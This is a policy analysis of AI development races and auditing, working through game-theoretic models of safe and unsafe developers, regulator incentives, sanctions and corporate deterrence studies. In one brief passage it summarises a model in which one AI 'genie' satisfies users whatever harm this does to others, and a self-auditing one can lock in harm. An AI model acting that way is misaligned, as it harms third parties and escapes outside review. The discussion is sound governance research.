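Suppose *c* is 0.5, *R* − *v* is 1.5 and all users trust AI. Regulators then benefit from enforcing the rules only while more than a third of developers are unsafe. As developers become safer, regulators stop enforcing the rules, developers become unsafe again, and the cycle can repeat. Enforcement is therefore unreliable, though this is still better than the result for bounties in Bova and colleagues' model, because regulators enforce the rules some of the time.

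The outcome is better if users can see which regulators are careful and reject AI systems overseen by careless ones. A careless regulator then loses its income of *b*, so the formula gains a further term:

−*c* + *bx* + *x*(1 − *y*)(*R* − *v*).

Regulators now gain from enforcing the rules even when every developer is safe, as long as users trust the system and *b* is larger than *c*. With *b* at 4 and *c* at 0.5, simulations ended with careful regulators, safe developers and trusting users. With *c* at 5, regulators lost money by enforcing the rules, and reputation was not enough to produce safe development. If good audits of frontier models are very expensive, the government may therefore have to subsidise them as well as publish information about auditors.

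Ordinary users are unlikely to study auditors' records, but insurers, large customers and journalists might do it for them. They would need to know how often repeat audits had confirmed or contradicted each auditor's findings, and how many serious faults it had missed. The FRONTIER Act would give them little of this information. It exempts IVO reports held by the government from public records requests, so outsiders would mostly see the redacted copies that developers publish. It also requires a yearly government report on the number, capacity and independence of IVOs, but that report need not cover how often their assessments were right.

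## How rivalry between firms changes the problem

Whenever an auditor stops one AI developer, its rivals gain, so they have a motive to misuse the auditor. But each developer also has a reason to want a strong auditor, because being careful is less of a competitive disadvantage when rivals have to be careful too. In one mathematical model of an AI race, punishing only the developers that break a safety pledge works better than punishing every developer that takes risks. However, the model leaves out harm to the public, and including it makes a much stronger case for sanctioning developers that never made a pledge.

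### Punishing a company and punishing a person

When a regulator suspends a developer's models, its rivals can gain sales, whereas other drivers gain almost nothing when a court takes away a careless driver's licence. Suppose a regulator suspends the models of Elm, one of the five invented developers with a joint auditor, for three months. If Elm normally sells $1 billion a month and 60 per cent of those sales move to the other four, they gain $1.8 billion. They may therefore exaggerate their evidence against Elm or press for a longer suspension. Rivals can still be useful informants, because they know how much work careful monitoring takes, but the auditor has to check their tips itself.

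An auditor of frontier models may have only five or ten companies to watch, whereas courts deal with thousands of drivers. If one company stops cooperating, the auditor loses sight of a large part of the industry. An official may also hesitate to suspend a model that hospitals or the army rely on, so the largest developers may come to expect leniency. But with so few developers, an auditor can visit them all, and an industry-wide agreement needs only a few signatures.

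A fine on a company also hurts people who did nothing wrong. Shareholders lose money, customers may pay higher prices, and the manager who ignored the warnings may already have left with her bonus. The shareholders' complaint is fairly weak, since they would have kept the profit if the risk had paid off, but customers and junior staff have a stronger one. This is more of an objection to very large fines than to an order to stop a model, because the order protects people no matter who was at fault. A law can also punish the managers responsible, which an auditor with only a contract can't do. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would threaten prison for anyone who wilfully violates an order.

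Companies can resist sanctions in ways that few individuals can. They can lobby against a law, as technology trade associations did with California's SB 813. They can delay a sanction in court, as Alpine Securities did when FINRA tried to expel it, or move their work to another country. These tactics don't make a justified sanction unjustified, but an auditor whose authority ends at a border cannot sanction a developer that moves across it, and one that cannot afford a long lawsuit may drop a good case.

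An auditor that works with several developers sees secrets that they hide from one another. METR, for example, had access to the most capable internal models of four rivals in early 2026. An evaluator who has seen how one company speeds up its research could reveal the method just by asking another company whether it has tried the same thing. Developers that fear such leaks will show the auditor less and may not accept its authority at all. The auditor can assign a separate team to each developer, but that makes it harder to compare companies.

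Rivalry can also strengthen an auditor's position, because a developer may want a stricter auditor as long as it covers competitors too. If developers continue developing AI because they fear less responsible competitors, as Samuel Marks wrote, an auditor with power over all developers helps each one do what it already has reason to do. This is roughly Raz's test for legitimate authority. An auditor that has a contract with only one developer cannot help in this way, because it has no power over the others.

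Companies also have a weaker claim to be left alone than people do. A company exists because the law lets its owners act as a single body with limited liability, and the law can attach conditions to that privilege. A company can't go to prison either, so mistakenly sanctioning one is usually less unjust than mistakenly sanctioning a person, unless the sanction puts the company out of business.

### A race between two developers

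Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled a race between two developers for supremacy in some field of AI. In each round, a developer either follows safety procedures or skips them. The two share a market worth *b* per round in proportion to their speeds. A safe developer has a speed of 1 and pays a cost of *c*, while an unsafe one has a speed of *s* and pays nothing. With *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and *s* = 1.5, and with nobody checking, a developer earns the following in one round:

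- −1 + 4/2 = 1 if both are safe
- −1 + 4/2.5 = 0.6 if it is safe and its rival is unsafe
- 1.5 × 4/2.5 = 2.4 if it is unsafe and its rival is safe
- 4/2 = 2 if both are unsafe

The developer that finishes first also wins a large prize, and developers that finish together share it. Suppose the prize is 10,000 and the race takes 100 rounds at a speed of 1. Two safe developers then win 5,000 each, or 50 per round. An unsafe developer needs only about 67 rounds, so it wins 150 per round against a safe rival and 75 against an unsafe one. But it also has a chance *p* of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. Adding the prize to the income from each round gives these average payoffs per round:

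| Developer | Rival | Without a disaster | Average if *p* = 0.2 | Average if *p* = 0.6 | Average if *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 51 | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 152.4 | 121.9 | 61.0 | 15.2 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 77 | 61.6 | 30.8 | 7.7 |

Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if 51 > 77(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above about 0.34. If the prize is so large that the income from each round hardly matters, the threshold is 1 − 1/*s*, or 0.33.

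To predict what developers will actually do, Han and colleagues assume that they tend to copy whoever is more successful. Safe behaviour then has the advantage if it earns more on average against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. This requires 51 + 0.6 to be more than (1 − *p*)(152.4 + 77), so *p* has to be above about 0.78. For a very large prize, this boundary is 1 − 1/(3*s*). The two boundaries create three zones:

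- Above 0.78 is the "compliance zone", where safety is better for both developers and they mostly choose it.
- Between 0.33 and 0.78 is the "dilemma zone", where both would do better if both were safe, but they mostly end up unsafe.
- Below 0.33 is the "innovation zone", where both do better by taking the risk, and they mostly take it.

Developers face a dilemma when *p* is 0.6. Two safe developers get 51 each, but if only one skips safety, it gets 61 and its rival gets 0.6. If both skip it, each gets only 30.8. Han and colleagues conclude that in a short race like this one, only the dilemma zone needs regulation.

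Near the top of the dilemma zone, developers cheat on safety more because they fear an unsafe rival than because they want an advantage over a safe one. If *p* is 0.7, a developer with a safe rival gets 51 by being safe and 45.7 by being unsafe, so it has no reason to cheat if it knows its rival is safe. But if the rival is unsafe, the developer gets 0.6 by being safe and 23.1 by being unsafe. An auditor might solve this problem without punishing anybody, by inspecting both developers and convincing each that the other is safe. On these numbers, that works only if *p* is above about 0.67, because at lower risks a developer gains by cheating even when it knows its rival is safe.

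More competitors make the dilemma worse. With five developers, the upper boundary rises from 0.78 to 0.94, because it is more likely that at least one of them is unsafe and wins the race.

Han and colleagues also let an auditor in their model catch unsafe developers and take away their income for that round, but this hardly matters in a short race. Even if the auditor catches an unsafe developer in every round, the developer loses only 2.4 of the 152.4 it would otherwise earn. The result is the same if it loses its income in later rounds too. To deter a developer, a sanction therefore has to slow it down or take away the prize, so a long suspension would deter it much more than a fine based on current sales.

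Monitoring works better in a very long race. If the race lasts a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round. An auditor that catches half of all unsafe rounds then cuts an unsafe developer's income against a safe rival from 2.4 to 1.2. That is barely more than the 1 the developer would earn if both were safe, before counting the risk of a disaster.

### Punishing every unsafe developer

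In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), safe developers can punish unsafe rivals by slowing them down, for example by reporting them to the authorities or refusing to work with them, but this also slows the punisher. Suppose that after the first round, punishment cuts the safe developer's speed from 1 to 0.7 and the unsafe developer's from 1.5 to 0.5. The safe developer then needs another 141 rounds to finish and the unsafe one needs 197, so the safe developer wins the prize.

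Punishment makes safe behaviour much more common in the dilemma zone. But the punisher also wins in the innovation zone, so developers become careful even though both would earn more by taking the risk. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. A competitor's sanctions also deserve suspicion, even when the target was unsafe, because the competitor can win the race by imposing them.

If punishment slows both sides by 1, the punisher stops completely while the unsafe developer continues at a speed of 0.5. Punishment then does less to reduce unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone. Safe developers can also leave the punishing to others. Once every developer is safe, those willing to punish earn no more than the others, so the willingness to punish can fade and unsafe developers can return. An outside auditor whose job is to impose sanctions would avoid this problem.

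In the model, a safe developer can reward another safe developer by slowing itself down to speed the other up, perhaps by sharing knowledge or staff. These rewards do not cause over-regulation. But punishment usually reduces unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone at least as much as rewards do, except when rewards slow the giver a lot and speed up the recipient by much more.

### Punishing only broken pledges

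To avoid over-regulation, a regulator would need to know which zone a race is in, but it rarely knows *p* in advance. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) suggests letting developers sort themselves. Before the race, each developer can offer to sign a safety pledge, which takes effect only if its rival signs too. If a developer signs and then skips safety, its rival or an outside institution slows it down. A developer that openly refuses to sign is never punished, but developers willing to sign will skip safety when they race against it.

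The payoffs above show how the pledge works if signing barely reduces them. When *p* is 0.2, two developers that sign and keep their word get 51 each, while two that refuse get 61.6 each, so they refuse and take the risk. When *p* is 0.6, two that sign and keep their word still get 51 each, but one that refuses gets only 30.8 because its rival skips safety too. A developer that signs and breaks its word gets 61, more than it would get by complying, so sanctions are needed only against developers that cheat.

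In the simulations, developers that openly refused to sign a safety pledge were the most common type at low risks. At medium risks, the most common were those that signed, kept their pledge and punished cheats, and at high risks, those that were safe without signing. The results were similar when an outside institution punished the cheats. Without pledges, slowing down every unsafe developer caused over-regulation at low risks, whether an institution or rivals did it. Some cheats survived when punishment was inefficient, so the pledge still needed an effective sanction.

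This favors authority by consent, because an auditor could improve safety without any right to punish developers that refuse to sign, and without anyone measuring the risk first. A real auditor could also impose something close to the model's sanction, which slows down a developer that cheats. That resembles a contractual obligation to stop, which courts are more willing to enforce than a large private fine.

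But developers consent to the pledge partly because their rivals threaten to race against them if they don't sign. If those rivals stayed safe regardless, a developer that refused to sign would get 61 when *p* is 0.6, more than it would get by signing and keeping its word. A real developer might also struggle to carry out this threat when it has more than one rival. It mostly trains one frontier model at a time, so it can't be careful towards a rival that signed and reckless towards one that didn't. Han and colleagues analysed the pledge only for pairs of developers and left larger agreements to later research. One large developer that refused to sign might therefore undo the agreement for everyone, which is why a minimum number of signatures matters.

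### What changes when a disaster harms the public

In these models, a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. In a supplement to the 2019 paper, Han and colleagues let a disaster harm a safe rival as well, and neither boundary moved in a short race. This is not surprising, because a safe developer that has lost to an unsafe one has only 0.6 left to lose. The supplement doesn't model harm to anyone outside the race.

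Public harm is simple to add. Measure everything in units of what a developer earns when both are safe, and ignore the small income from each round. Two unsafe developers then earn *s*(1 − *p*) each on average. If each disaster also costs outsiders *h*, safety is better for everyone together when

1 > *s*(1 − *p*) − *ph*,

which means that *p* has to be above

(*s* − 1) / (*s* + *h*).

With no harm to outsiders, the boundary stays at 0.33. If a disaster costs outsiders 8.5 times what a safe developer earns, the boundary falls to 0.05, and at 48.5 times, it falls to 0.01. The developers' own payoffs have not changed, so they still mostly take the risk whenever *p* is below 0.78. The dilemma zone now covers nearly all of the former innovation zone.

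The risk to outsiders reverses the argument for leaving developers alone if they refuse to sign. Suppose *p* is 0.2 and *h* is 8.5. Two developers that refuse each gain 0.2 by taking the risk, but each does outsiders an average of 1.7 in harm. Unlike the developers, the outsiders have not accepted the danger. The signers' threat to race against anyone who refuses also looks much worse, because carrying it out would endanger the same outsiders.

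Pledges may therefore be enough when a failure mainly hurts the company that caused it, such as when a trading program loses its owner's money. When a failure could kill strangers, a law that covers every developer is a better basis for sanctions. Developers would then be punished for breaking a safety rule, not for refusing to sign a pledge. Like Locke's argument, such a law justifies punishment without consent but doesn't entitle just any private auditor to impose it.

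The sanction would also have to be large. When *p* is 0.2, an unsafe developer facing a safe rival has an expected payoff of 121.9, and it would have to lose about 58 per cent of this before being safe gave the higher payoff. The highest EU fine for a general-purpose model is usually 3 per cent of turnover. The payoffs here are invented, but they suggest that a fine alone will not deter a developer that expects to win a very large prize.

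A defender of faster development could fairly object that the model also leaves out AI's benefits to outsiders. Suppose that, if no disaster happens, outsiders gain as much from getting the technology sooner as a safe developer earns. With *h* at 8.5, the boundary then rises from 0.05 to about 0.14. So including the public strengthens the case for sanctions when the possible harm is much larger than the benefit of speed, but does not justify punishing every risk.

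Other assumptions in the model are also questionable. A safe developer wins no prize even when a disaster eliminates its rival. If it could finish the race alone and collect the whole prize, developers would become safe once *p* was above about 0.54, rather than 0.78. Developers in the model also learn by copying the winners of many earlier races, but the race to build the most powerful AI might happen only once.

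### Later models and experiments

Most models of this kind assume that the winner takes nearly everything. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, a 2026 review, points out that AI development doesn't have to work this way. For example, companies might share safety tests or agree in advance to spread extraordinary profits more widely. A smaller prize would reduce the temptation to skip safety work, so ordinary fines would matter more.

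*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can choose any speed from a complete stop to full racing at every moment, while safety research advances at a steady rate. In one pattern the paper examines, the leader gets a certain distance ahead of safety research and then pauses until either the research or its rival catches up. But full racing by both firms also remains an equilibrium, even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI possibly can, because neither firm gains by slowing down alone. More money for safety research alone may therefore not end a race. An auditor that both firms trusted might help by confirming to each that the other had paused.

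A sanction could also backfire. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people based their choices partly on what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. A suspended developer falls behind, so it may be tempted to neglect safety when it resumes work. An auditor should probably watch it most closely just after the suspension ends.

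*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a similar game with AI models as the players. The game lasts at least five rounds and nine on average. The leading models followed more extreme strategies than people did, so simulations with AI players may be a poor guide to how companies run by people would respond to an auditor. A disaster in this game still harms only the player that took the risk.

*The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) does include harm to the community. In its model, villagers can take their wishes to either of two genies, which stand for AI systems. One tries to make each villager feel satisfied, whatever this does to the neighbours. The other first checks each wish for harm, and may change or refuse it. Villagers share their experiences and can slowly switch between genies.

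The careful genie can win if enough villagers already use it and news of the other genie's harm spreads before the village runs out of resources. But its win does not always protect the village, because the careful genie audits itself. If its idea of harm differs too much from the villagers' values, it can leave them worse off, and once everyone uses it, they no longer switch back. Even a genie that shares their values can lock in harm that appears only much later. The model has no outside auditor that punishes companies, so it offers little direct evidence about sanctions. It does suggest that customers' choices cannot replace an auditor, and that an auditor's own standard needs regular outside review.

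### What deters real companies

Research on real companies provides only modest evidence that punishment alone deters offending. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) reviewed studies of laws, inspections and penalties. Punitive sanctions tended to reduce offending, but few of the effects were statistically significant. Regulatory policy, such as inspections, had a consistent effect on individuals but not on companies. Less rigorous studies tended to find stronger effects, so the true effects may be smaller than the averages.

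Two years later, *What Works?* (Schell-Busey and Simpson, 2016) combined 80 results from 58 studies. This time, regulatory policy was the only single approach that significantly deterred companies, though not in every type of study. Combinations of approaches consistently deterred both companies and individuals. The two reviews differ on inspections, so an auditor shouldn't rely on inspections alone. The result for combinations fits Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid of persuasion and penalties.

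Some studies have found much larger effects, mostly on companies other than the one that paid the fine. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, studied water pollution by 217 large American pulp and paper mills between 1988 and 1996. In the year after a regulator fined one mill, violations across the state fell by about two-thirds. Nearly all of this drop came from the regulator's tougher reputation, and the other mills responded to it almost as strongly as the fined one. This reputation effect fell to about 27 per cent in the second year.

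Formal orders and notices that cost the mills no money had no detectable effect. This is discouraging for auditors that can only send warnings, although the study did not test what happens when an auditor publishes its findings. The mills reported their own pollution, so some could have hidden violations after a fine. Shimshack and Ward looked for signs of this, for instance by checking whether reports changed when an inspector was present, and found none.

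The mills also had good reason to watch what happened to their neighbours, because the same regulator could fine them next. An AI auditor whose contract covers only one developer would not have this effect on the others, however severely it punished that developer. To deter rivals, it would need the authority to sanction them too. There are also so few frontier developers that there may be too few sanctions for developers to learn from.

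A sanction can make companies outside the regulator's reach behave worse. *Enforcement Spillovers* (Evans, Gilpatric and Shimshack, 2017) followed several hundred large American factories. In the year after a factory was fined, other factories in its industry and state polluted 9 to 13 per cent less, and factories in other industries in that state polluted slightly less. But factories in the same industry in other states, up to 600 miles away, polluted 3 to 4 per cent more.

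Competition is the likely explanation. A factory under pressure from its regulator produces less, so its rivals can sell more, and those under another regulator have no new reason to be careful. The increase was larger among companies with only one factory, which suggests that companies were not just moving production between their own factories. Evans and colleagues roughly estimate that the extra pollution in other states could cancel up to 70 per cent of the improvement among unfined factories in the state that imposed the fine.

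Frontier developers compete worldwide, so their customers could easily switch to a foreign rival. If an American auditor suspended one company's model and a less careful company abroad took over its business, the world might end up little safer. The same could happen within one country if an auditor had power only over developers that had signed a pledge.
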